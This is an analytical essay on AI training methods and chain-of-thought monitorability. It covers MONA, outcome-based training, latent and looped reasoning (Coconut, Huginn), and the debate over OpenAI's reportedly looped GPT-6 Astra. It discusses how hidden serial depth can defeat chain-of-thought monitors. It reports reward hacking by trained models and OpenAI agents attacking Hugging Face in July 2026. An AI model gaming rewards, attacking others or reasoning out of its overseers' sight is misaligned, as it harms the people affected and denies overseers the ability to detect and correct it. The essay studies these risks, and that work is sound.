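The researchers expected agents trained with MONA to perform worse, because it teaches only plans that make sense to the overseer in advance. Their example is "Move 37" by AlphaGo, a program that plays Go. The move baffled experts at first but turned out to be brilliant, and an agent trained with MONA would probably never have found it. Two of the experiments hardly measure this loss, because the extra reward that ordinary training earned there came from cheating. The simulated world hints at it, since the short-sighted agent did the task less reliably when the researchers made the overseer's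 predictions less accurate. Letting the agent look a few steps further ahead restored good performance without cheating, at least up to a point.

MONA therefore lets developers trade performance for safety, but these experiments don't yet show how much performance a frontier developer would lose. Farquhar and colleagues advised against using it on the systems of the time, whose cheating people could still detect and correct. They wanted it ready for systems whose plans people cannot follow.

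### How well the case fits the worry

The shift to outcome-based training best matches the scenario of a harder-to-align method outpacing a safer one in its efficiency and speed. Outcome-based training doubled V3's AIME score from the same pre-trained model, and several companies had reasoning models within about six months of o1-preview. Step-by-step supervision was displaced even though Lightman and colleagues had published their work on it 16 months before o1-preview, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes that developing a safer method first will be enough. It was displaced because it needed too much human work and because its scorers broke down under heavy training. Experiments on choosing among finished answers could not reveal these problems.

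The claim that outcome-based training is harder to align has weaker support. Cheating is a persistent problem with the method, and Anthropic's experiment suggests that it can spread to other behaviour. But nobody has trained an equally capable model on step-by-step judgements, so no fair comparison exists. The available step scorers were also easy to fool, and the new models wrote out more of their reasoning than the old ones. In mathematics and programming, outcome-based training may have been the better choice for safety as well as performance.

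Like the earlier switch to deep learning, this case provides little evidence of how developers would treat a method that only cut costs, because outcome-based training gave models abilities that V3's conventional training had not.

The risk is greater in work that no program can grade properly. DeepSeek limited its use of reinforcement learning for such work because it had no reliable reward. Companies have strong reasons to overcome that limit, since much valuable work, such as running a business or advising a client, has measurable results whose quality is hard to judge. A developer could already reward profit or customer ratings, but misconduct can raise those scores, so Uesato and colleagues' warning would fully apply.

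## Reasoning without text: how it works and what it gains

Outcome-based training led models to write longer chains of thought, and each extra token takes computing power and time. Since late 2024, researchers have built models that do part of their reasoning in internal numbers instead of text. If such models were more capable for the same money, developers would have a reason to build them, even though internal numbers are harder to read than English.

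### What a token leaves out

After its last layer, a transformer turns its internal state, a long list of numbers, into a probability for every token in its vocabulary and picks one token. With the 100,000-token vocabulary that the *AI 2027* scenario uses as an example, that choice carries only about 16.6 bits (log₂ 100,000). A state made of 4,096 sixteen-bit numbers can hold 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 bits, nearly 4,000 times as much.

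The ratio overstates the loss. Much of the internal state may matter only for choosing the next word. Attention also gives later tokens access to what the layers computed for earlier ones, so the model keeps far more of its earlier work than 16.6 bits per token. Text limits how many steps in a row a model can take more than it limits the model's memory.

Writing out reasoning has other drawbacks. In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) point out that a model spends about the same amount of computing on every token in a chain of thought, although most tokens only keep the sentences fluent and a few need difficult planning. According to *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026), choosing one token at a time makes precise calculation possible but risks committing to a wrong step early. An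 internal state can instead keep several possibilities open.

### Coconut: feeding the internal state back in

Hao and colleagues, most of them at Meta, built Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought". It writes tokens like any other language model until a marker switches it to latent mode. It then stops converting its internal state into tokens and feeds the state from its last layer back in as the next input. Each state it feeds back is a *continuous thought*. After a set number of these, another marker returns the model to writing tokens.

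Nobody has a collection of good continuous thoughts for a model to imitate, so training starts from written solutions. If a solution has three steps, the model first learns to write all three. The researchers then replace the first step with one or two continuous thoughts and train the model to write the remaining steps and the answer. Next they replace the first two steps, and so on until only the answer is left in words. The training rewards a continuous thought for helping to predict the text that follows but does not require it to summarise the step it replaced.

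The tests used GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019. One version used the same staged training but replaced the continuous thoughts with pause tokens, which carry no content and only give the network more room to compute.

| Method | School mathematics (GSM8k) | Logic (ProntoQA) | Logic with more planning (ProsQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written chain of thought | 42.9% | 98.8% | 77.5% |
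| Coconut | 34.1% | 99.8% | 97.0% |
| Staged training with pause tokens | 24.1% | 100.0% | 96.6% |
| Answer only | 16.5% | 93.8% | 76.7% |

On ProntoQA, a logic test, Coconut was as accurate as written reasoning and used 9 tokens per problem instead of 92.5. But pause tokens did equally well on both logic tests, so the gain there came from the staged training rather than from feeding states back. Feeding states back did help on mathematics, where Coconut scored ten points higher than pause tokens. Written reasoning scored almost nine points higher than Coconut on mathematics but used three times as many tokens.

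The logic problems do show how a model can reason without committing to one path early. In one problem, about a character called Alex, the first step could lead to any of four invented categories. When the researchers made Coconut start writing after a single continuous thought, it gave its top choice, "lempus", a probability of only 0.33. After a second thought, it gave 0.87 to "rorpus", on a different branch. A written chain of thought would have had to pick one of the four at the start, and the model trained to write its reasoning often took a wrong branch and then made up a link to get out of it.

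Researchers can sometimes read a little of this reasoning. When Hao and colleagues converted the first continuous thought of a mathematics problem into words, the result often matched an intermediate value in the calculation. *Reflections on Neuralese* explains why this check is incomplete. A continuous thought improves on a token only by carrying information that a token would lose, so converting the thought into words loses that information too.

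### Recurrent depth: running the same layers again

Recurrent depth adds computing steps to the processing of each token by running some layers more than once. For example, a four-layer network that runs layers 2 and 3 three times follows the order 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3, 4. It takes eight steps in a row before it writes anything, which doubles its serial depth from four layers to eight, but it still stores the weights of only four.

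Coconut can add far more, since its depth grows with every continuous thought. Ten continuous thoughts would take the same four-layer network to forty steps, while the looped network still has to write a token after eight steps. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) applies the same rule to designs that pass on the whole list of token probabilities instead of one chosen token, even though these look closer to ordinary text.

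Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built the first large language model of this kind, Huginn, with 3.5 billion parameters. Its eight stored layers are two opening layers, a block of four that it repeats, and two closing layers. With 32 repeats, it runs 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers, somewhat more than the 94 in Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, one of the deepest open-weight models of 2025.

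Each repeat receives the original input along with the result of the previous one, which keeps the calculation tied to the question. During training, the researchers varied the number of repeats at random, averaging about 32, so that the model would work with more or fewer repeats. To save memory, they adjusted the weights using only the last eight repeats.

Training succeeded on the third attempt. In the first, the internal states became almost identical for every token and training stalled. In the second, the model learned to ignore the loop, so it predicted text no better with 32 repeats than with one. Scaling the numbers inside the network differently and lowering the learning rate fixed both problems, neither of which small test models had revealed.

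After training on 800 billion tokens, Huginn solved 34.8% of the GSM8k mathematics problems. OLMo-7B-0724, an open model with twice the parameters and more than three times the training text, solved 28.9%. OLMo 2, a later and better-trained model of that size, solved 61.9%. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge where guessing scores 25%, Huginn got 31.4% and OLMo-7B-0724 got 50.2%. These scores fit Geiping and colleagues' hope that a small model doing a lot of computing would learn to work things out more than to memorise.

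They also trained a twin of Huginn that ran the block only once. After 180 billion tokens of training, Huginn solved 9.0% of the mathematics problems and the twin solved 1.8%. But Huginn ran 132 layers for each token and the twin ran eight, so Huginn did about sixteen times as much work. Training Huginn took nearly as much computing as a conventional model with 32 billion parameters would need. The comparison therefore shows that looping helps, but not whether a developer would gain more by using the same computing for a bigger ordinary model.

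A looped model can use more computation on some tokens than on others, which addresses one of Hao and colleagues' complaints about text. Geiping and colleagues let Huginn stop repeating once its prediction had settled, and it took on average 3.5 more repeats on questions about moral scenarios than on high-school mathematics. They also tried starting each token from the final state of the previous one instead of from random numbers, which saved one or two repeats and needed no retraining. This change would also join the separate loops into one unbroken chain across tokens, so recurrent depth is technically close to full latent reasoning.

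### Latent reasoning in larger models

By 2026 researchers were training models more capable than GPT-2 to reason in continuous thoughts. In *A Model with No Head and Many Thoughts*, Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2026) replaced the computationally heavy conversion into tokens with a small network during the reasoning stage of two models, with 1.5 billion and 3 billion parameters. This reduced the computation for each reasoning step and raised the chance that at least one of several attempts at a problem would succeed. That measure favours methods that explore many routes, so it is a weaker test than getting the answer right the first time.

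Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Reasoning*, went further and dropped step-by-step generation. A small separate network produces all the latent reasoning at once, and the main model then answers. They report better results than Qwen3's built-in hybrid reasoning. Because the small network runs only once, it replaces a long chain of thought without adding much hidden serial depth. A developer who only wants to save tokens may therefore not need long hidden reasoning.

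Existing latent methods typically use only around ten latent tokens, according to *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (2026), whereas R1 wrote thousands of tokens on a hard mathematics problem. Other researchers have had a model think briefly in internal states and then write out a derivation to check the result.

### Whether loops pay

Looping could spread quickly if developers could add it to models they already have. *Training-Free Looped Transformers* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests this without changing any weights. Simply repeating the middle layers hurts performance, and six repeats cut the average score on 16 tests by almost 18 points. This happens because each layer adds a change to the internal state, and the later layers have learned to work with a state that has received each change once. Chen and colleagues therefore split the change into smaller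 steps. With two repeats, for example, each applies half of the change, and the second recalculates the change from the state the first produced.

This raised the score of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model by 2.6 percentage points on MMLU-Pro, a difficult knowledge test, and by 2.0 on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. Among the smaller models, the average gain grew with size, from 0.2 points at 0.6 billion parameters to 0.9 at 4 billion. But a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 gained only 0.2 points on GPQA. That model is a *mixture of experts*, which uses only some of its weights for each token, so its size may not be the only reason for the small gain.

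*There Is No Free Loop* (Sukthanker and Cameron, 2026), a Microsoft study, provides better evidence on the size of the gain. It compared each looped model with an unlooped copy that had the same further training. The looped models repeated a quarter of their layers, which increased the computation per token by about 25%. The scores are averages over two mathematics tests.

| Parameters | Without the loop | With the loop |
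|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 44.2% | 48.3% |
| 4 billion | 82.7% | 82.3% |
| 9 billion | 86.5% | 85.9% |

Only the smallest model gained, and the small losses of the others could be due to chance. The larger models still had room to improve, since the 9-billion-parameter model scored up to 13 points above the 4-billion one on harder tests, where the loop made almost no difference. Sukthanker and Cameron also tried a training-free loop on an 8-billion-parameter model and found no significant gain. An ordinary 14-billion-parameter model took about 1.3 times as long as the looped one and did clearly better on the harder of two mathematics tests.

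Even the gain at 0.8 billion parameters has limited value. An ordinary 4-billion-parameter model scored 83%, against 48% for the looped small model, and took only 1.4 times as long per token. The loop makes sense where memory is fixed, such as on a phone. Sukthanker and Cameron do not know why small models benefit and larger ones do not. They post-trained their loops on at most half a billion tokens, while earlier successful conversions used tens of billions.

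Training a model with loops from the beginning gives better results but makes the comparison with ordinary models harder. Running one block twice takes about as much computation as running two different blocks once, and the two different blocks can learn different things. *Truncate or Not?* (2026) finds from its scaling law that a developer who can choose any model size should use no loops at all, whatever the computing budget, although its best looped design comes close to loop-free models with fewer parameters. *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (2026) reports that looped models given the same computation as ordinary ones consistently do worse at predicting text and recalling facts, but match or beat them on reasoning tests.

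Ekbote, Pagnoni and colleagues at Meta reached a similar result in *How to Loop Your Transformer* (2026), training models with up to a billion parameters and as many as 32 loops. At a fixed model size, adding loops helped up to about 16, after which the gains stopped or reversed. Giving each loop its own small correction to the shared weights improved results and required 1.1 to 4.3% more parameters. A model with twice as many separate layers did better still with a similar amount of training compute, but it needed 51% more parameters. *Parcae* (2026) also finds that the benefit of extra loops when the model is used levels off predictably.

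Looping looks more promising for mixtures of experts, because each repeat can send a token to different experts and so do something new. In *Sparse Layers are Critical to Scaling Looped Language Models* (2026), a looped mixture of experts averaged 37.1 on a set of tests, against 36.9 for an ordinary model, with 12% fewer parameters. Plain looping scaled worse than the ordinary design, and an unlooped mixture of experts scaled best of all, so the results support combining the two only if memory matters. *SMELT* (2026) reports that most earlier studies matched the number of parameters but ignored the extra computing. According to Sukthanker and Cameron's summary, looping still helped when *SMELT* matched the parameters, the computing and the memory used while generating.

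These experiments are all too small to settle whether loops are worthwhile in a model like OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Ekbote and colleagues' biggest training run used about 10²¹ operations, nearly 20,000 times fewer than GPT-4's. *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (Raschka, 2026) connects Astra's reported recurrent depth with this research. A frontier developer has the resources to train with loops on trillions of tokens, and earlier models trained that way competed with ordinary models several times their size.

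### Arguments for and against a general move

The most common argument for latent reasoning is that text throws away information, but experiments have weakened it. Latent reasoning has thousands of times the capacity of text, yet in Coconut's tests it has so far cut the number of tokens only by a factor of three to ten, and pause tokens did about as well where the saving was greatest. The spare capacity may become useful in longer chains, but a model would first have to learn to use it. Words also have the advantage that they can't be slightly off, whereas a small error in a list of numbers can grow from step to step.

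Supporters also point to the growing share of money that goes into reinforcement learning. AI companies used to spend about a hundred times as much on pre-training as on post-training, but xAI's announcement of Grok 4 in 2025 seemed to imply about equal spending on the two. In reinforcement learning, a model has to generate its solutions one token at a time anyway, so a design that must work in sequence is at less of a disadvantage than in pre-training.

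Work in 2026 has complicated this argument, because rewarding latent reasoning is harder than rewarding text. When a model chooses a token, the choice has a known probability that training can raise or lower, but a continuous thought isn't chosen from a list of options. *Latent Thought Credit* (2026) proposes sampling several latent thoughts for a question and writing several answers from each. If three of four answers after thought A are right and only one of four after thought B, A scores 0.75 and B scores 0.25, and training favours thoughts like A. Comparing these two thoughts takes eight answers. Recurrent depth avoids the difficulty, since a looped model still chooses tokens and developers can reward it as they do now.

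The strongest argument on the other side comes from pre-training, where an ordinary transformer learns from all the words of a passage at once. Coconut with six continuous thoughts needs seven passes, one after another, which Hao and colleagues, who proposed it, named as a problem to solve. A looped model repeats its layers for the whole passage at once, so it needs more computation but can still train in parallel. Huginn trained this way on 800 billion tokens, using 4,096 chips. The objection still holds against Coconut but is much weaker against recurrent-depth models such as Huginn.

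Delay is a particular problem for recurrent depth. On a standard Nvidia chip, Sukthanker and Cameron's loops made each token take 1.2 to 1.3 times as long. At 1.25, the loop is worthwhile only if the model needs a fifth fewer tokens or gives noticeably better answers. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) adds that each repeat normally stores its own record of the earlier tokens, so memory use grows too. Geiping and colleagues found that Huginn could overwrite these records and keep only four repeats' worth without doing worse on a conversation test.

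Ekbote and colleagues worked on reducing the delay. In their version of *parallel looping*, the second repeat for a token uses the result of the first repeat for the token before it. That result already exists, so all the repeats can run at the same time. The original form of parallel looping lost much of the benefit of looping, but they recovered it by rescaling the two inputs to each repeat separately before combining them. If this works in large models, delay will be a much weaker reason to avoid loops.

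Written reasoning was expected to have an advantage in training data, because people have written down millions of worked solutions but no continuous thoughts. Coconut's results support this. Without staged training on written steps, it solved 14.4% of the mathematics problems, no better than a model that answered at once. Recurrent depth, however, needs no special examples and learns from the same text as any other model. Loops may also help a developer that is running short of text. In a 2026 study by Ekbote and colleagues, billion-parameter models with loops needed fewer training tokens to reach a given quality of prediction. Looping also used less computing when models had already seen a great deal of text for their size.

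Finally, customers like to see a model's reasoning because it helps them find out why the model misunderstood an instruction. At least one user has described moving to Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet for that reason. Companies also use written reasoning to detect misuse and to find weaknesses in their own models. Losing these benefits would be a serious drawback for a product that reasoned only in internal numbers. It would be less of a problem for recurrent depth, because a looped model still writes a chain of thought. Customers would see the text they are used to, but could not tell how much more computation the model was doing between the words.

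A new design's readability depends on its training as well as its architecture. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) examines a language model that refines its text over several passes instead of writing it token by token. The model keeps most of the transparency of a written chain of thought, even though it carries internal information between passes. According to the study, a similar model could become much more opaque after a large amount of outcome-based training, which developers are now using more.

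## OpenAI's Astra and the adoption of recurrent depth

Until September 2026, looped transformers appeared mostly in research papers and small models. On 1 September, two days before OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that the company had used recurrent depth in the model. According to the article, the technique improved Astra's performance but meant that Astra "and others like it" would reveal less of their thinking.

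Hashim (2026) writes in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that the claim came from an anonymous source "with knowledge of Astra's development". He explains that looping is commercially attractive because it gets more performance out of a smaller, cheaper model. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, an essay posted the next day, says The Information also reported that OpenAI was limiting its use of loops to keep the chain of thought legible.

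### What OpenAI has said

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied on X within hours that the company cares deeply about monitoring the chain of thought, and that the depth of the computation in its current frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4", its leading model of 2023. He did not deny that Astra uses recurrence. When Hashim asked for more detail, OpenAI referred him to Pachocki's post. Korbak and Balesni, the first two names on the 2025 position paper about monitorability, soon made similar statements.

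Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki is also an author of that paper, which asked developers to report changes of this kind. OpenAI gave its figure for depth only after the press had reported the technique. Pachocki promised to share more details of the architecture later.

The figure limits Astra's depth but doesn't specify its design. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's depth, so nobody outside the company can convert "a factor of two" into a number of layers. As an illustration, the blog Astral Codex Ten assumes 120 layers for GPT-4 and 180 for Astra. If GPT-4 did have 120 layers, Astra could have up to 240, counting repeats. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* guesses that Astra runs three or four loops, reasoning that the network without its loops is probably shallower than GPT-4 but at least half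 as deep. An 80-layer network could run three times within the limit, and a 60-layer network four times. But OpenAI reportedly loops only part of the network (Kahn 2026, *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*). A 60-layer network that loops only 20 of its layers could run them ten times and stay within 240.

It is also unclear how looping saves money. Kahn describes it as a way to use less computing power on each prompt. Since loops add computing to every token, the saving would have to come from writing fewer tokens or storing fewer weights. The second route has some support. A commenter on the essay discussed a July 2026 paper about a looped model called Loopie. It reportedly runs about 30% faster than an ordinary model doing the same work per token because it makes better use of the chip's memory bandwidth. Loopie's developers used the gain to make the model bigger.

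### Why the defence depends on depth

Pachocki's figure is reassuring only if serial depth is what lets a model reason without writing its reasoning down. Between one written token and the next, repeated layers add as much serial depth as separate ones.

*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, from the safety organisation Redwood Research, gives a formula that makes the point concrete. The depth of a standard transformer is roughly

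layers × (4 · log₂ width + log₂ length + 17),

where the width is the number of values in the internal state, the length is the number of tokens in the text, and both logarithms round up. With a width of 4,096 and a text of about a million tokens, each layer adds 48 + 20 + 17 = 85 steps. A 60-layer network then has a depth of 5,100. If the developer loops the whole network twice, the depth rises to 10,200, exactly the depth of an ordinary 120-layer network. Developers have added layers to their models for years without any protest from safety researchers, so on this defence Astra's loops deserve no more alarm than the same number of real layers would.

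Raschka calls the loops "just a tiny architectural tweak." Reusing layers does not by itself suppress a chain of thought, so he suspects that The Information either misunderstood the technique or meant a different one. A looped model may need fewer intermediate tokens, but so may any larger model. He says OpenAI's customers already see this when they move from GPT-5.6 Luna to the larger GPT-5.6 Sol.

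Looping might make a network a little easier to interpret than an ordinary one of equal depth. The repeats share their weights, which restricts what each can learn to do. If a developer trains the model to work with a varying number of loops, its state after every loop also has to be good enough to produce a word. One commenter on the essay tried this with Ouro, a looped model with 2.6 billion parameters, and found that for over 95% of tokens the word was the same after every loop. A monitor could therefore look only at the few tokens where extra loops changed the word. The commenter added that many of these changes affected only phrasing, and that seeing a change does not explain it. Others who had worked on Huginn agreed that its loops were partly readable, but thought single words were a poor substitute for sentences of reasoning.

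### How much a factor of two allows

A doubling of depth is small compared with latent reasoning, which could multiply depth by a thousand. But *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* finds that the depth of open-weight models has hardly grown in recent years, because developers have preferred to let models write more. None of the open-weight models that reason in text has a depth above 17,000. At the recent pace of growth, ordinary scaling would take years to match a doubling through loops.

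Doubling a model's layers may also more than double the length of the tasks it can do without writing anything down. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* cites research in which 1.3 times as many layers were enough to double that length. If the rule held, twice as many layers would allow tasks about six times as long (1.3^2.6 ≈ 2, and 2^2.6 ≈ 6). The researchers were not confident in the 1.3 because their experiments on open-weight models had several confounding factors. Repeated layers would probably help less than new ones, according to the essay, since they add no new weights.

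One programmer tested Astra directly by giving it and other OpenAI models long chains of simple sums, with visible reasoning switched off, and measuring how many steps each could complete correctly half the time. Astra managed about four times as many as GPT-5.6 Sol and seven times as many as GPT-4. Astra could sometimes guess the result without doing every step, so he changed the sums to prevent this. All the scores fell, but Astra still managed about three times as many steps as the other models. No one has independently replicated the test, and better training could explain part of the lead. But it does show that a model "within a factor of two" of GPT-4 in depth can be much further ahead in calculation without written reasoning.

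OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra's chain of thought is less monitorable than those of earlier OpenAI models. Zvi writes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, did worse still in some tests. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the loops are responsible. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* calls the cause of the decline unclear but considers the public evidence consistent with greater depth being a significant part of it. Pachocki expects monitoring to become harder for reasons unrelated to the architecture.

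Pachocki also did not specify whether his figure was the depth for each token or for a whole long answer. In an ordinary transformer the two are nearly the same, but in a looped model they can differ. Suppose the model makes ten passes over each token but, to save memory, keeps records of only five, so that the sixth pass overwrites the record of the first. When the model starts its first pass on the next token, it reads what the sixth pass on the previous token left behind. The hidden chain then grows by about five passes with every token, regardless of what the model writes. Huginn could save memory in this way. There is no evidence that Astra does, and if it did, Pachocki's statement would be seriously misleading. OpenAI could settle the question in one sentence by saying which records Astra keeps.

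### The critics' case

Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, initially wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead writer of *AI 2027*, reacted with an obscenity. Both had read that OpenAI was moving towards hidden reasoning, but neither had yet seen a figure for how far.

The figure changed the argument but did not end it. Several experts told Kahn they feared that OpenAI would make the technique normal and that its competitors would copy it and take it further. Astra's own reasoning was not necessarily their main worry. Kokotajlo replied to Pachocki along the same lines, saying that OpenAI's restraint would not remove the danger. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that, if the report was accurate, the company seemed to have violated "one of the few redlines that exists in the AI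 industry". As Hashim explains, some people value the line because it is simple. A rule never to trade monitorability for performance is easy to state and check, while a rule that allows small trades invites an argument about every further step.

The second argument is that looping makes those further steps easy. Greenblatt's greatest concern was a "natural progression" from Astra to a model that reasons almost entirely in its internal numbers, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026), which reprints a TechCrunch article. Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, did not know whether Astra was much harder to monitor than earlier models, but he objected that OpenAI could now massively increase the recurrence.

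Unlike an ordinary network of equal depth, a looped network can be made deeper after training. A developer who wants a deeper ordinary model has to train a new one, at greater cost, but a looped model can be trained with few loops and run with more later, with little or no extra training. Huginn's developers did this when they ran the model at 64 loops, a number rarely used in its training. OpenAI might also have trained Astra with many loops but limited it to a few in use. If so, it could lift the limit whenever a competitor pulled ahead. Three more doublings would take a model from twice GPT-4's depth to sixteen times. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* concludes that twice is probably too little for the most worrying kinds of hidden planning, but that ten or twenty times might be enough.

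Researchers disagree about where the danger begins. Fabien Roger, a safety researcher, proposed 100,000 consecutive operations as the point at which a model no longer relies mainly on text. By his way of counting, which is coarser than Redwood's, one pass through GPT-3 takes about 400 operations, so the model could loop 250 times before reaching the limit. Geoffrey Irving, another safety researcher, thought a limit in the hundreds was more sensible. If Irving is right, a few loops would use up much of the limit.

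The evidence on whether many loops are useful favours OpenAI's defenders. An AI model prepared the essay's summary of the literature, and the essay's author had only partly checked it. According to this summary, one set of looped models got worse between three and six loops and collapsed at nine, although a modified version trained stably with twelve. Larger models have used fewer loops. Huginn averaged 32, Ouro used four, and Loopie, which has 20 billion parameters, used two. Loopie's developers say their work overcomes a long-standing finding that extra parameters help more than extra loops for the same amount of computing. A loop control with only two or three useful settings would be much less dangerous than the one Shlegeris fears.

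Compute also limits the number of loops. According to Astral Codex Ten, every loop uses compute that the model could have used to write more tokens, so for a fixed budget there is a best balance between better tokens and more of them. OpenAI presumably found it at a small number of loops. But that balance depends on today's training methods and will shift if someone learns to train long hidden reasoning well, so it restrains developers only while using few loops is also the profitable choice.

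### Whether readable reasoning could have lasted

Joshua Achiam, who has worked on safety at OpenAI, is among those who think readable reasoning was never a lasting safeguard. On this view, it was a mistake to organise the whole field around something so brittle, because models were always going to stop needing to write out their reasoning, or stop writing it plainly. One undecided commenter on the essay added that the chain of thought may give people a false sense that they understand a model, and that without it they might judge the risks they are taking more accurately.

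Some of OpenAI's statements suggest that its models' reasoning is becoming harder to monitor. Pachocki called monitorability "fragile" and wrote that it was "unfortunately trending in a negative direction". One of the company's job advertisements mentioned preparing for the possible loss of monitorability. If outcome-based training is already making reasoning less readable, a ban on loops would postpone the problem without solving it.

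Peter Wildeford, policy director of the AI Policy Network, a think tank in Washington, gave the best practical answer. When OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026, reading the agents' chains of thought was one of the few ways investigators could piece together what had happened. OpenAI has since promised more such monitoring in real time and deployed Astra with additional checks on its chain of thought. A safeguard that will fail in a few years can still catch serious misconduct now. It also gives researchers time to learn to read a model's internal numbers, a science that Astral Codex Ten describes as still in its infancy. Achiam's view is therefore a good reason to develop other safeguards, but a weaker reason to give up this safeguard early. The undecided commenter conceded much the same, since building the same models with no monitoring would clearly be worse.

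### Who else has used it

The Chinese developer Nanbeige released a looped model before OpenAI did. Its Nanbeige 4.2 is an open-weight model with 3 billion parameters, trained from scratch on 28 trillion tokens, that runs its 22 layers twice. It is the first notable open-weight looped model that Raschka knows of, and he described its design about two months before the Astra report. Nanbeige's researchers found two passes the best compromise, because more passes brought barely any gain and made training much slower and more expensive.

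| Model | Date | Loops | What supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn, 3.5 billion parameters | February 2025 | 32 on average | Published research |
| Ouro, 2.6 billion parameters | 2025 | 4 | Published research |
| Nanbeige 4.2, 3 billion parameters | about July 2026 | 2 | Its developer's technical report |
| Loopie, 20 billion parameters | July 2026 | 2 | Published research |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | undisclosed | Unnamed source; OpenAI has not denied it |

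The Information compared Astra's design to Huginn's, which was public 19 months before the Astra report. Nanbeige took about 17 months from the same starting point. These intervals suggest that the idea itself gave nobody an advantage, but they do not measure how long it takes to copy OpenAI, because Nanbeige moved first and both could draw on published work. A competitor would have to discover how to make loops worthwhile in a very large model, and OpenAI has published nothing about that.

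Nobody has confirmed that Anthropic or Google has followed. The Information reported in a second article that both Anthropic and Google DeepMind were already discussing the technique, according to Cadena 3's *OpenAI presenta una técnica de razonamiento que genera preocupación*. Any competitor would discuss it after such a report, and possibly before it. Five months earlier, *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026), a paper by Google DeepMind researchers, had argued for looking beyond the ordinary transformer. It considers tasks in which a model has to keep track of something that changes, such as the position of a ball hidden under one of three cups that are repeatedly swapped. Each new position depends on the last, and an ordinary transformer works out each update a little higher in its stack, so after enough swaps it runs out of layers. Adding depth that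 varies with the task is one way round this, and having the model write down intermediate steps is another. The paper shows that Google's researchers see a reason to want such designs, but it is not evidence that a Gemini model uses one.

Anthropic's use of recurrent depth is only a rumour. Tech Newsday's *Open-source project proposes loop-based architecture for Anthropic’s Claude Mythos* (2026) reported that in April 2026 a project called OpenMythos proposed that Claude Mythos was a recurrent-depth transformer and wrote code for what it might look like. The project worked from published research and had no inside information about the model. The programmer who tested Astra's mental arithmetic tried to run the same test on Anthropic's Claude Fable models, which might have hinted at whether they use recurrent depth, but Anthropic's systems blocked his requests.

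OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in November 2026, after shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. Whether either model loops its layers, or does so more than GPT-6 Astra, is unconfirmed. By late November, twelve weeks after the first report, there was one reported case of recurrent depth among frontier developers, and it was unconfirmed. This is weak evidence that competitors have held back, because companies rarely publish the architecture of their best models, and the public learned about Astra's only through a leak.

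Competitors cannot improve their existing models simply by switching loops on. In October 2026 the Lithuanian company Digisensus tried this with two of Alibaba's open-weight models, without further training. *Looping transformers on the most popular open-source models* describes dozens of settings for a 27-billion-parameter model and 34 for a 125-billion-parameter one. None raised the score on MMLU-Pro, the difficult knowledge test, by more than chance would. Several made the smaller model worse, by up to about 0.6 percentage points. A developer that wants loops in a large model therefore probably has to train with them, so a decision made in September would not affect a product until the developer's next big training run had finished.

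Chinese developers are adding hidden depth in another way. The smaller model that Digisensus tested has 48 layers, out of 64, with a running memory that changes as the text goes on. Moonshot's Kimi K3 uses the same type of layer. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* finds that these layers give Kimi K3 significantly more depth per layer than a standard transformer has, and calls the change "somewhat concerning" for monitorability. These models caused none of the alarm that Astra did, although anyone can download them and count the layers. A taboo on loops alone would miss them, but a limit on depth, the quantity Pachocki used to defend Astra, would cover both these models and models with loops.

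## How fast new methods spread between developers

OpenAI is still the only frontier developer reported to have used recurrent depth, but the abilities of its Astra model spread faster than the design. In October 2026, less than two months after Astra's release, The Information's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Becomes Top Distillation Target for China’s AI Labs* reported that the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied on the model's output.

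*Diffusion lag* is the time between one developer first using a method or capability and its rivals matching it. The term covers three different delays, though people often quote a single figure for it. A rival has matched a capability when its model does the same tasks about as well, whether or not it uses the same method. It has learned a method when its researchers can make the method work. It uses the method at scale when it has trained its main models that way and released them to customers.

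A company can reach one of these points without the others. DeepSeek's small models, for example, matched some of R1's ability by imitating it, without using R1's training method. Huginn's developers learned to train a looped model, but it was far less capable than the best models of its day. For a method that is harder to align, the time until rivals use it at scale matters most, because the method is dangerous only in powerful systems that people run. However, nearly all the measurements are of capability, because outsiders can see test scores but usually can't see how a company trained its models.

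### GPT-3 and its imitators

The most detailed case is GPT-3, which OpenAI published in May 2020. Ben Cottier's *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, written for Rethink Priorities, follows it and eight similar models until late 2022. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, after seven months. Meta released OPT-175B after 23 months, a deliberate copy of about the same quality that researchers could apply to download. The only other deliberate attempt to copy GPT-3 that Cottier knew of, by the volunteer collective EleutherAI, had not succeeded.

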